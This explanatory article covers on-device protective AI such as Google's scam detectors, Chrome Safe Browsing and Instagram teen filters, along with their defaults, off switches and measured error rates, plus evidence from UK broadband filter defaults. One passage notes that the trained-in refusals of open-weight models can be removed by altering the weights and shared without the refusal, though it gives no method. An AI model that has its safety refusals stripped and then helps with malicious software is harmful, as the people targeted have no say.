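# Protective AI that users can switch off: safety defaults and user autonomy

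## What is protective AI on a personal device, and how can it be removed?

Protective AI is software that uses a trained model to detect a threat or unwanted content and then warns the user, blurs the content or blocks it. Phones, browsers and messaging apps now come with it. It flags phone calls that sound like fraud, covers nude images in teenagers' messages and checks web pages for signs of a scam. Much of it is local, or on-device, meaning it runs on the user's own phone or computer and not on a company's servers. The owner can usually turn it off.

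Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a 2026 company post, describes a call to Majik B., an IT professional in California. The caller seemed to be from Majik's bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address and described a suspicious charge. Majik stayed on the line longer than he normally would, until his Pixel phone displayed a scam warning. He hung up, opened the bank's app and found no fraudulent charge.

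Google chose this story to promote the feature, so it isn't evidence of how often the feature works, but it does illustrate how much one setting can matter. Google ships the detector, Scam Detection for calls, turned off. Only people who have turned it on in the phone app's settings get the alert, which consists of a sound, a vibration and a notice on the screen. Majik would have had no warning under the default setting.

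That factory setting is the default, which applies if the user does nothing. An opt-in protection, such as Scam Detection for calls, is off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out protection is on until the user turns it off. The retention rate is the share of people given a protection by default who leave it on. If an app blurs images for 1,000 people by default and 900 leave the blurring on, the retention rate is 90%. Some designs have a lock, which stops the user from turning the protection off, either permanently or for a time.

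Detectors also make mistakes. A false alarm is a warning or block triggered by something harmless, such as a call from a real bank employee. A miss is a real threat that the protection lets through. The off switch adds a problem that a better model cannot fix, the coached switch-off, in which an attacker talks the owner into turning protection off.

### How Google's call detector works

Scam Detection applies only to calls that could be scams, and never to calls with the user's contacts, according to Google's 2025 launch announcement, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The announcement does not explain how the phone decides which calls from unknown callers could be scams.

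When a call does qualify, a model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens. On the Pixel 9 and later phones, this is Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for personal devices. Older Pixels, back to the Pixel 6, use smaller machine-learning models, which did less well than Gemini Nano in Google's own tests. The model looks for speech patterns common in fraud, such as, in Google's example, a caller asking for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. Google built the detector for scams that start innocently and turn dangerous partway through, whereas traditional spam filters try to stop a bad contact before any conversation begins.

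The phone doesn't keep audio or transcripts of calls, or send them to Google or anyone else, according to Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards so that the other person knows the feature is on. If the model rates a scam as highly likely, the phone alerts the user, who decides whether to tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Android has since started hanging up on bank impostors itself, which covers the kind of call Majik received, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*.

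A protective feature's default setting matters only on phones that have the feature. By December 2026, Scam Detection for calls worked on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan, according to Sharma (2026) in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*. Owners of other phones cannot turn it on.

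### How Chrome's page detector works

Chrome's scam detector splits the work between the user's computer and Google's servers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) described the original design, which targeted pages that pretend the visitor's computer has a virus and then sell a useless repair or ask for remote access. The process starts when a page does something typical of these scams, such as using the keyboard lock function, which lets it capture key presses. Chrome then gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a model on the user's computer, to extract security signals, including what the page is trying to get the visitor to do. Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which combines them with its existing data on the site to assess whether the page is likely a scam. If it is, Chrome puts a warning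 in front of the page.

Running a model in the browser, on the user's machine, was meant to catch malicious pages quickly and to check the same version of a page that the user sees. Bawa and colleagues reported that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so many are gone before Google's crawlers find them. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless version.

Only some users get the full benefit. Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* lists three levels: Enhanced, Standard and none. Standard is the default and covers known dangers. Chrome sends the model's signals to Safe Browsing only for people who have opted in to Enhanced Protection. Standard users benefit later, once Google has added the scam page to its blocklist, which will often be too late because these pages exist so briefly.

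Enhanced Protection requires users to give up some privacy. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, the mode sends the company real-time data that includes the addresses of visited pages, a small sample of page content, and information about downloads, browser extensions and the system. Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* reports that more than a billion Chrome users have it on anyway, so an opt-in protection can be widely used.

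In October 2026, Google moved the Gemini page checks to its own servers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*. Under Enhanced Protection, Chrome can now share the pages a user visits and the contents of the clipboard with Google, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*. The clipboard check is for "ClickFix" attacks, in which a page persuades visitors to copy a malicious command and run it themselves as a supposed repair. Chrome also now shows a full-screen warning for dangerous sites and a pop-up for suspicious ones, where Google is less confident in its verdict.

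Chrome's scam detector was never entirely local. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the browser's local model powers scam detection "without sending your data to the cloud". That description fits the 2025 design only loosely, because Chrome sent the model's summary of the page to Google, and it doesn't fit the October design at all.

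### Which protections are on by default?

Scam Detection for text messages is on by default, unlike Scam Detection for calls. It is part of the Spam Protection setting in the Google Messages app and checks only conversations with people outside the user's contacts. In October 2026 Google announced a stronger, opt-in mode for the app, which adds analysis on Google's servers and a local check for malicious links on brand-new sites, according to Simons (2026) in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*. The mode began to reach users later that month, and the older level of protection is now called Standard, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*. A related detector, which checks notifications from other chat apps, is on by default on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection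 on your Pixel phone*.

Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner for harmful apps, is also on by default. It checks apps when they are installed and periodically afterwards, and it can disable or remove harmful ones. Google recommends leaving it on but lets the owner turn it off.

Instagram blurs images that appear to contain nudity in teenagers' direct messages. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* states that users under 16 need a parent's permission to change this setting, as do older teenagers whose parents supervise the account. Google Messages has a similar blur, which is on by default for users under 18 and opt-in for adults, according to Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages*.

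| Protection | If the user does nothing | Who can turn it off | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for calls | Off | The user, for one call or for all | Still off by default; more countries and some Samsung phones |
| Scam Detection in Google Messages | On | The user | Stronger opt-in mode since October |
| Scam Detection for chat notifications (Pixel) | On | The user | Feature now also on phones from Motorola, Xiaomi and others |
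| Play Protect | On | The user, with some exceptions | No switching off during calls with unknown contacts |
| Chrome Safe Browsing | Standard on, Enhanced off | The user | Enhanced page checks on Google's servers since October |
| Instagram nudity blurring for teenagers | On | Users aged 16 or over; younger users with a parent's permission | Still on by default |

Google explained this exception in its launch announcement, writing that call detection is off "to give users control", because call audio is "more ephemeral" than messages, which the phone stores anyway. In 2026 Google again cited user control but didn't compare calls with messages.

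The difference may exist because phone conversations normally leave no trace, so people may object to software listening in even if it keeps nothing. Control alone cannot explain it, because users can turn off message detection as easily as call detection. The amount of data that leaves the phone cannot explain it either. The call detector sends nothing to Google, while the message filter, which is on by default, uploads any link in a message for checking, and Google may also briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages.

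Another Google feature, fake call detection, fits this reading. It warns the user when someone imitates a contact's number, and it is on by default. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) explains that a contact's phone silently confirms that it is placing the call. If the confirmation is missing, the receiving phone checks with the contact's real device and warns the user if that device is not making a call. The feature does not analyse speech, so strictly it is not protective AI as defined here, but it suggests that Google is hesitant to listen to calls rather than to intervene in them.

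### Ways to remove protection

The mildest form of removal is to dismiss one warning. Tapping "Not a scam" during a call clears the alert. In a chat notification, tapping it also turns off Google's detection for that conversation "for a while". A person who only wants to clear a false alarm may not realise that later messages from the same sender will arrive unchecked.

A pause lasts longer but ends by itself. The in-call menu turns Scam Detection off for the current call only. Since December 2026, users have also been able to pause Advanced Protection, an opt-in bundle of Android's stricter security settings, for three hours. It then turns back on automatically (Lee and Farafonova, 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*).

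A protection switched off in the settings stays off until the user turns it back on, which may never happen. Switching it off can also remove more than the user intended. Scam Detection in Google Messages has shared a switch with the ordinary spam filter, so someone who turns off the filter loses the scam warnings too. Turning off Play Protect, by contrast, may not stop all of its interventions. Engadget's *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know* mentions reports that Google has removed risky apps from phones whose owners had turned Play Protect off. It also lists cases in which the switch is unavailable, such as on some accounts that a school or employer manages.

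Chrome automatically downloads a local AI model of about 4 GB, which annoyed many users enough that they looked for a way to remove it. Deleting the file by hand neither disables the AI features nor stops Chrome from downloading the model again, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings deletes the file, disables the features and prevents another download. Many users did not yet have that setting in May 2026. Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) told them to change two experimental settings before deleting the model's folder, and warned that a later update might undo the change.

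The same model also helps users write text, summarises web pages and organises tabs, as Brink explains in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*. Someone who deletes it to free up space, or because they dislike AI writing tools, could therefore lose a layer of scam detection without intending to. The October move to Google's servers probably makes that loss smaller for people with Enhanced Protection. Chrome also uninstalls the model automatically when the device runs low on resources, and some computers never receive it because the download requires about 20 GB of free space.

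The most lasting way to remove a protection is to replace the software. Fake call detection works only if both people use Google's phone app, so a user who switches to a different app loses the protection, and no setting in the new app can restore it.

Replacement can be most complete with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Such a model may come with one or more safety layers, meaning any parts of an AI system intended to prevent harmful output or action. A safety layer can be a separate filter, which the person running the model can leave out. It can also be a trained-in refusal, a learned tendency to decline certain requests. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters, so removing it means altering the model itself. Once someone has published an altered copy, other people can download it and use it without the refusal.

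### Whom does the protection protect?

Scam Detection for calls protects the user from other people. If Majik had left it off and lost money, he would have borne most of the loss himself. At least when he is thinking clearly, he also wants what the software is meant to provide, which is protection from scammers. Turning the detector off might be a mistake or a reasonable response to too many false alarms, but either way the risk is mainly his to take.

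Other protections guard users against their own choices. Instagram reminds teenagers to close the app after 60 minutes of use in a day and mutes their notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. These features are simple timers with no trained model, but they show the purpose clearly. The user may want to carry on, and the protection exists because someone else thinks they should stop, or because they would think so the next morning. Nudity blurring partly serves the same purpose. It shields a teenager from whoever sent the picture, but the rule that a 14-year-old needs a parent's permission to remove it also guards against the teenager's own wish to look.

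Protective AI can also shield other people from the user. Google may suspend people who send spam through its messaging service. Recipients can turn off their own spam filters, but spammers have no setting that prevents suspension, and offering one would make little sense. Training a model to refuse to help write malicious software also protects other people. A company can keep that refusal in place when the model runs on its servers, but when the model runs on the user's own computer, the user can remove the refusal meant to restrain them, and the people who would be harmed have no say.

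## How well does it protect people, and how often is it wrong?

A person who turns off a protection loses whatever harm it would have prevented. A simple formula gives the expected amount:

harm prevented = chance of meeting the threat × share detected × share of warnings heeded × loss per incident

Here, "threat" means a scam or attack that would succeed without a warning, because an alert doesn't help someone who would have hung up on the caller anyway.

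Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, cite figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which received about half a million complaints about phone scams in the first half of 2024. One in five of the people complaining had lost money, for a total of $229 million, or roughly $2,300 per victim. (The median loss is about $1,200, but an expected loss needs the mean, which a few very large losses pull up.) We can estimate how much a scam detector saves someone using three invented numbers: a 1% chance each year of getting a scam call that would succeed, a 60% chance that the detector catches such a call, and a 50% chance that the person hangs up when warned. The detector then saves this person an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $2,300, or $6.90 a year.

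A saving of about $6.90 a year per user is small enough that a few annoying false alarms could make switching the detector off seem sensible. Across ten million such users, though, the saving is $69 million a year, and it varies widely from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of receiving such a call and $20,000 to lose would save $600 a year on average with the same detector.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a detector that catches every scam prevents no harm if everyone ignores its warnings. The formula leaves out the harm false alarms do and any other protection the user would still have, both of which matter to someone deciding whether to switch the detector off.

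### Scam websites

The best recent evidence on the share of scams detected comes from Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*. They built an AI investigator that opens a suspicious site, clicks through its pages, fills in forms with made-up details and checks the site's claims against web searches. From 1 to 28 October 2026, they ran it on a public stream of newly certified web domains. It flagged 4,054 of about 553,000 working sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 of those were scams.

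They then visited each scam site with four widely used protections. Google Safe Browsing ran in Chrome with Enhanced Protection on, which is not the default setting. Microsoft SmartScreen is the default protection in Edge. Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web are extensions that users add themselves.

| Protection | All scam sites, at first | Credential phishing, at first | Other scams, at first | All scam sites, after seven days |
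|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing (Enhanced) | 16.3% | 44.1% | 7.9% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 41.6% | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 36.8% | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% | 46.1% |

Together, the four tools initially caught only 27.5% of the sites. Detection rates differed more between types of scam than between any two products. Together, the tools caught 61.2% of credential phishing sites, which imitate login pages to steal passwords, but 17.4% of other scam sites, such as fake shops, lenders and investment platforms. A fake shop may look and behave like a real one until the goods fail to arrive, so a quick check of its front page often finds nothing wrong.

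Safe Browsing initially caught 34.2% of the tech support scams, the original target of Chrome's Gemini check. That is about twice its overall rate, but SmartScreen (37.9%) and Norton (38.5%) did slightly better. Safe Browsing caught only 4.8% of home improvement scams and 5.4% of rental scams.

Coverage roughly doubled within a week, partly because the researchers reported every site to all four companies as soon as they found it. The companies confirmed that these reports helped them identify 412 sites. Delay also matters because people visit sites before they are flagged. Safe Browsing took a median of about 96 hours to flag a fraudulent shop and about 30 hours to flag a site posing as a bank.

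Nearly 59% of these scam sites were still up after seven days, so most had time to find victims. Google's figure of under ten minutes for the average malicious site's lifespan describes a different population, because Kaur and colleagues could only investigate sites that stayed up long enough.

Chrome protected against one in six of the new scam sites in the sample, but the sample counts each site once, whether it had a million visitors or none. If Google finds the busiest scam sites first, Safe Browsing prevents a larger share of the harm than of the sites. The sample also leaves out scams on older domains, so one in six isn't a measure of Chrome's overall protection. The sample does show that a large share of new scam sites gets past every major tool, and that these tools give very little protection to someone who relies on them to spot a fake shop.

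How much protection a user loses by turning off Safe Browsing depends on what other tools they have. Norton alone caught 20.1% of the sites and all four tools together caught 27.5%, so a Chrome user with Norton's extension would lose at most 7.4 percentage points of initial coverage. A user with no extension would lose all 16.3 points.

Better detection is possible, but it takes longer. ReDence caught 98% of 1,551 scam sites in a laboratory test, using two small models that need only 3.4 GB of graphics memory. But it took a median of 44 seconds per site, and few people would wait that long for a page to open.

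### Scam messages and false alarms

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) measured both kinds of error for text messages. They collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted as screenshots on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. For harmless messages, they used a public dataset of more than 230,000 ordinary chat messages. They asked four language models whether each text looked like a scam, using a one-line prompt meant to imitate what an ordinary user would type.

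LLaMA 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, did best. It missed 6.9% of the scams and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless messages. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Its interface also refused to assess about 4% of them because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity, which gives scammers an easy way to avoid being assessed. Mistral Fraud, which its developer had trained specifically to detect fraud, labelled 60.2% of the harmless messages as scams, which makes it useless in practice. None of the four models is the one that Google runs on phones, and all are now old, so the rates are a better guide to the kinds of mistake to expect than to the best that current AI can do.

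The models did well on messages with a standard script, such as fake delivery notices and unpaid road tolls. They did worst on scams that begin with a friendly text to a "wrong number" and build a relationship before asking for money. The first message in such a scam may be identical to an honest mistake, and no model can distinguish the two from the text alone. In the Reddit data, reports of scams that depend on a reply, as these do, grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that depend on a link.

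Checking links doesn't fill the gap. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from the messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal had no record of anyone checking 22,344 of them, and no engine had ever flagged 64% of the rest. So only about a tenth of all the links had drawn a warning from any engine, although some links led to legitimate services such as WhatsApp, which no engine should flag.

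Even when a model wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages, most of its warnings can be false alarms if scams are rare. Suppose that LLaMA 3.3 checks 100,000 messages and that 1 in 1,000 is a scam. It would catch about 93 of the 100 scams, but it would also flag about 500 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so any given warning would probably be wrong. If 1 message in 50 were a scam, the same error rates would make about four out of five warnings correct.

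| In 100,000 messages | If 1 in 1,000 is a scam | If 1 in 50 is a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 93 | 1,862 |
| Misses | 7 | 138 |
| False alarms | 500 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 79% |

If *p* is the share of messages that are scams, *d* the share of scams detected and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When scams are rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. At 1 scam in 1,000, catching every scam would raise the share of true alarms only from 16% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be true, the model would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, less than a fifth of the rate it achieved. The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare threats, including checking commands before an AI coding agent runs them.

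There is a good reason for Google's Scam Detection to skip messages from the user's contacts. Scams are much more common among messages from strangers than among all messages, so a larger share of the same model's warnings are correct when it checks only strangers. However, it misses every scam sent from a contact's hijacked account.

The false alarm rate depends on which harmless material the detector checks. The chat dataset that Lu and Butler used contains everyday conversations, but a real phone also receives bank alerts, delivery notices and appointment reminders. These look much more like scams, so the 0.5% rate may be too low. ReDence's false alarm rate, by contrast, was much lower in real use than in the laboratory, where it wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 harmless sites, or 3.1%. At that rate it would have raised about 17,000 false alarms during its October run, but it raised 12. This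 is probably because Kaur and colleagues had chosen the laboratory's harmless sites to match the scams, with real shops for fake shops and real lenders for fake lenders, while most new websites resemble neither. A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a product will be wrong unless the test material resembles what its users receive.

### Do people heed the warnings?

Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings on real phone calls. They recruited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted adults in the United States for an interview about "unsolicited online communication". The day before the interview, each participant received an unannounced call with a recorded scam message. One version offered a lower interest rate, and the other claimed there was legal action against the person's Social Security number. Both asked the listener to press 1.

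Each of the three groups had 24 people, half of them blind. One group heard only the scam. The second first heard a short warning that the call was probably a scam and that they should hang up. The third first heard a contextual warning, which also gave a reason, such as that government agencies never ask about Social Security numbers over the phone.

Only two people pressed 1. Both were blind and had heard the contextual warning. One pressed it by accident because of a screen reader problem. The other did it on purpose to waste the scammer's time, reasoning that the scammer could not rob someone more vulnerable while on the line with them.

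Most participants never answered the call. In the group without a warning, seven of 24 people answered, and all seven hung up on their own. Because nobody in that group complied, the result does not show that warnings stop people from complying, despite the paper's title.

The groups were also too small to reveal a realistic effect. If a scam fools one person in ten, a group of 24 will contain no victims about 8% of the time. Reliably showing that a warning cuts the rate from 10% to 5% would have required more than 400 people in each group. A recorded message is also an easy scam to resist, whereas a live caller who knows the victim's name and address, like the one who phoned Majik, can answer doubts and explain a warning away.

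The interviews are more informative than the count. Many participants who hung up after hearing a warning gave it as their reason, and participants valued the explanation in the contextual version, particularly for the Social Security scam. Nearly all the sighted participants would have preferred a warning on the screen, whereas blind participants welcomed the spoken ones. So the form of a warning can determine whether someone benefits from it. But the experiment didn't establish what share of warnings people heed, so the 50% in the worked example remains a guess. The experiment also couldn't measure how people respond after months of false alarms, because every warning in it was correct.

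### Antivirus software

For antivirus software, researchers can count infected computers instead of measuring each term of the formula separately. The available figures date from the time of Windows 7, but they show how hard it is to compare users with and without protection. According to ITBusiness.ca, a Microsoft study from around 2013 found that users without antivirus protection were 5.5 times more likely to have an infected computer. Taken at face value, that would mean antivirus software prevented about 82% of infections.

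A lower infection rate among people who keep antivirus software running can't be taken at face value, because nobody assigned the protection at random. These people may also install updates and avoid pirated software, which would reduce their infections even if the antivirus did nothing. This is called confounding, where a difference between the groups that affects the outcome is mistaken for an effect of the software. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) found that malware attacks correlated with users' computer expertise and with habits, including how much they used the network and peer-to-peer file sharing.

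But habits probably don't explain the whole gap. If users were either careful or reckless and antivirus software had no effect, a 5.5-fold difference would require recklessness to be at least 5.5 times as common among the unprotected as among the protected, which is a very sharp division. Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Some malware disables antivirus software, so a computer may be unprotected because it is infected.

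A trial with real users avoids some of these problems. Microsoft's *Evaluating anti virus products with field studies* explains that laboratory tests are automated and ignore how people behave and where they use their computers. Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal therefore sold 50 people discounted laptops, all with the same antivirus product, and asked them to use the machines normally and bring them in for regular checks. The university reported that over four months, 38% of the computers were exposed to malware and 20% became infected, even though the antivirus received regular updates. Protected users still got infected fairly often, but the trial doesn't show how much the antivirus helped, because no group went without it. Deliberately leaving people's own laptops unprotected would be hard to justify.

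Protection also depends on which app a person uses. *Security Apps under the Looking Glass* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of 86 security apps on an Android phone with six known malicious programs installed. Thirty-two apps detected all six, and 30 detected none. Some of the 30 never claimed to scan for malware, but their users may not have noticed. Most of the security apps had ratings above four out of five. Users notice false alarms and slow phones but rarely notice missed malware, so a good rating is weak evidence that an app protects anyone.

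### What is a default worth if the tool fails?

Instagram's protections for teenagers are a hard test of safety defaults, because younger teenagers cannot relax them on their own. In 2025 the children's advocacy group Fairplay and several partners published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of 47 safety tools that Meta had announced for Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, ran the first tests in March, and researchers from the group Cybersecurity for Democracy repeated them in June and July. The testers set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and hostile adults, and checked whether each tool did what Meta had promised.

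Of the 47 tools, eight worked as advertised. Nine worked with limitations, for example because users had to find and activate them. The other 30 were ineffective or no longer available. A tool fell into this group if testers could not find it or could get around it in less than three minutes.

Some of the failures were in tools that are on by default. Hidden Words is supposed to filter out offensive messages, but a message that insulted the recipient and urged suicide went from one teen account to another with no filter or warning. With Sensitive Content Control at its strictest setting, Instagram still recommended sexual content, violent videos and material promoting self-harm. In March, adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had said it would prevent this. Meta had fixed that fault by the second round of tests.

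Meta rejected the findings. Daily Sabah's *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone calling some of the assessments "dangerously misleading". Stone said teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. But Reuters reproduced some of the failures. Instagram blocked its teen test account from searching for "skinny thighs", a phrase long associated with eating disorders, but a search for "skinnythighs" returned anorexia-related content. In internal documents that Reuters reviewed, safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its automatic detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content.

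Both sides could be partly right. A filter that a determined teenager can evade in three minutes may still reduce the harmful content the average teenager sees, and Fairplay did not measure how often teenagers saw it. In the count of 30 failures, a minor, discontinued reminder also weighs as much as a broken message filter. But Stone's quoted statement gave no figures, and Meta is best able to supply them. The tests are more than a year old, so they don't establish which tools work today.

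Turning a tool on by default does very little good if the tool fails. Suppose that 95% of users keep a default protection that catches 5% of threats, while only 10% turn on an opt-in protection that catches 60%. If both groups face the same threats and heed warnings equally often, the default tool stops 4.75% of all threats and the opt-in tool stops 6%. A failing default can also do harm if parents who trust it pay less attention to what their children see. Reuters noted that the requirement for parental approval did work. A 15-year-old needed a parent's permission to change the message filter's settings, but the filter had still let the abuse through in the test.

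## How much does the default setting decide?

To measure how much a default decides, a company would have to offer the same protection to similar people, opt-in for some and opt-out for others, and compare how many end up with it. If 10% turn on the opt-in version and 70% keep the opt-out version, the default accounts for 60 percentage points. Companies rarely publish both numbers.

British broadband providers came close to running this comparison between 2013 and 2016. In July 2013 the four largest, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, agreed with the government to offer customers a filter against pornography, self-harm content and other material unsuitable for children. The filters ran on the providers' networks and blocked websites by category, so they were cruder than the detectors on today's phones. But customers could turn them off, and the providers offered similar filters in three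 very different ways.

### The British broadband filters

Sky launched its filter, Broadband Shield, in November 2013 and at first asked existing customers by e-mail whether they wanted it. Sky (2015) reported that fewer than 5% engaged with the e-mail. A year after the launch, only 3% of existing customers had turned the filter on, according to the BBC's *Sky switches on 'porn filter' by default*.

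New customers of BT, Sky, Virgin Media and TalkTalk were meant to have to choose during set-up whether to use the filter. The screen offered it with the box already ticked, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014), a summary of findings by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Most customers declined it. ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) gives Ofcom's figures for new customers who took the filter: 5% at BT, 8% at Sky, 4.3% at Virgin Media and 36% at TalkTalk.

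In January 2015 Sky e-mailed customers who had never made a choice about the filter and told them it would turn the filter on unless they declined. Sky said that once the filter was on, anyone who tried to open a site unsuitable for under-13s during the day would see a page where they could accept the setting, change it or turn the filter off. Most customers ignored the e-mail, so Sky switched the filter on for them.

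About 70% of customers in this roll-out ended up with some filtering. Baroness Benjamin gave the breakdown in the House of Lords' *Online Safety Debate* (2016): 61% had the "13" setting, 1% had the stricter "PG" setting and 8% had "18". The "18" setting blocks malicious software and phishing but leaves most of the web open, so Sky also quotes a figure of 62% for parental controls alone. The other 30% turned the filter off, according to *Parental controls for all following Sky decision?*, an article from the price comparison site Choose.

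| Method | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail invitation | Sky's existing customers | Under 5% engaged |
| Set-up screen that demanded a decision | New customers of all four providers | BT 5%, Sky 8%, Virgin Media 4.3%, TalkTalk 36% |
| Automatic activation after an unanswered e-mail | Sky customers from before November 2013 who had made no choice | 70% had some filtering, 62% had parental controls |

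### Why did the ticked box do so little?

A pre-ticked box is also a default, and leaving it ticked takes slightly less effort than unticking it. If people simply chose the easiest option, most new customers would have accepted the filter.

The set-up screen made all customers consider the question, if only for a second, and those without children could answer easily. Answering was also the quickest way to dismiss the screen. With automatic activation, it was quickest to ignore the question, which left the filter on. Some customers would have discovered the filter only when a page failed to open, and some may never have tried to open a blocked site in the daytime. Customers who wanted to remove the filter had to log in to their account, which a visitor or a child could not do.

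Sky explained the difference by saying that customers are often in a rush to get connected and don't trust or read pop-ups. It later added that many "automatically click no without considering the implications". Sky was defending its own policy, but the explanation is plausible. It also means that customers who refuse a filter on the set-up screen may have thought about it as little as those who keep one they never noticed.

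It isn't certain that every provider pre-ticked the box. Baroness Benjamin quoted Sky's evidence to a House of Lords committee, which described its old question as "Do you want it on, yes/no?" That question seems to have had no default. The BBC's *New broadband users shun UK porn filters, Ofcom finds* reports that TalkTalk credited its higher rate to its box being "pre-ticked", which would be an odd explanation if its competitors had done the same. So the low rates at the other providers may partly reflect how people answer a neutral question.

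TalkTalk's own history is a little more informative. The company had offered its filter since 2011, and 20% of customers took it before the compulsory screen was introduced, compared with 36% afterwards. The Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don't want filters* attributes the extra 16 percentage points to people who just clicked "continue". The group, which campaigns against such filtering, also asked whether the 36% included customers who had only turned on virus protection, in which case fewer homes would have a content filter. TalkTalk had also received a lot of publicity for its filter, which may have caused part of the rise.

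Virgin Media's 4.3% is a poor test of the screen, because only about 35% of its new customers were offered the choice. Engineers installed most of the connections and often skipped the question. Of the customers who chose the filter, 87% did so after their connection was already running.

### Why Sky's figure and Ofcom's figure differ

Ofcom reported that only 30% to 40% of all Sky's broadband customers had the filter by June 2015, as ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015) explains. Sky's figure was higher, at 70%, because it counted only customers in the automatic roll-out, which left out everyone who had already said yes or no to the filter. The Daily Mail missed this distinction and reported that seven in ten of all Sky's customers had the filter, according to ISPreview's *Do 7 out of 10 Sky Broadband Users Really Censor Adult Sites?* (2015).

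Sky didn't say how many customers were in the roll-out, but a rough calculation shows that both figures can be right. If 70% of the roll-out group and 8% of everyone else had the filter (8% was the rate among Sky's new customers in 2014), the overall rate is 0.70*x* + 0.08(1 − *x*), where *x* is the roll-out group's share of all customers. For that rate to fall between 30% and 40%, *x* must be between about 35% and 52%. Sky had 5.3 million broadband customers, so the group would have been between 1.9 and 2.7 million homes, which fits Sky's statement that it contacted "millions".

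The 70% overstates the effect of switching the filter on for every Sky customer, because the group excluded people who had already refused it. Customers who have ignored several messages about a filter are also unusually likely to ignore the next one. Ofcom's lower figure includes the refusers, so it is better for a cautious estimate. On that basis, automatic activation raised the share of Sky homes with a filter from under 10% to at least 30%. At the same date the rate was 14% at TalkTalk, 12.4% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT.

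The effect seems to have lasted. In July 2016, a year after the roll-out ended, Sky reported that around two thirds of these customers still used the software. From that month, Sky also switched the filter on for all new customers.

The comparison can't measure the exact size of the default effect. New customers got the set-up screens, mostly in early 2014, while long-standing customers got automatic activation in 2015, after another year of publicity about children's safety online. The four companies also had different customers and screens. Nobody ran a proper experiment, which would have assigned Sky's customers to the three methods at random.

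The figures are also a poor measure of filter use in homes with children, which the filters were meant for. BT told the BBC that 36% of its households with children used its filter, compared with 6% of all its customers. If both numbers are right, at most one in six BT homes had children. That seems low, so BT may have counted the two groups differently. But many of the people who declined the filter probably had no use for it. Conversely, many of the Sky homes that kept the parental controls probably had no use for them. If three in ten homes in the roll-out had children and all of them kept the controls, more than half of the homes that kept them would have had no children.

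The default probably made less difference to children than the jump from 5% to 62% suggests. Sky has not published a rate for families alone, so we can't know how many more children the automatic filter covered.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep default settings, and *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) uses them to organise the evidence. The first is effort, since changing a setting means finding it, understanding it and perhaps remembering a password. The second is implied advice, because people may assume that the company chose the setting as the sensible one. The third is that people tend to treat the current setting as something they own, and giving up something they have feels worse than never getting it. A parent may therefore feel that turning off an active filter makes their home less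 safe, but not feel the same about declining to add one.

If users keep a protective default because switching it off takes effort, more of them will switch it off when doing so is simpler. If they keep it because they take it as the company's advice, fewer should keep it when they doubt the company's motives.

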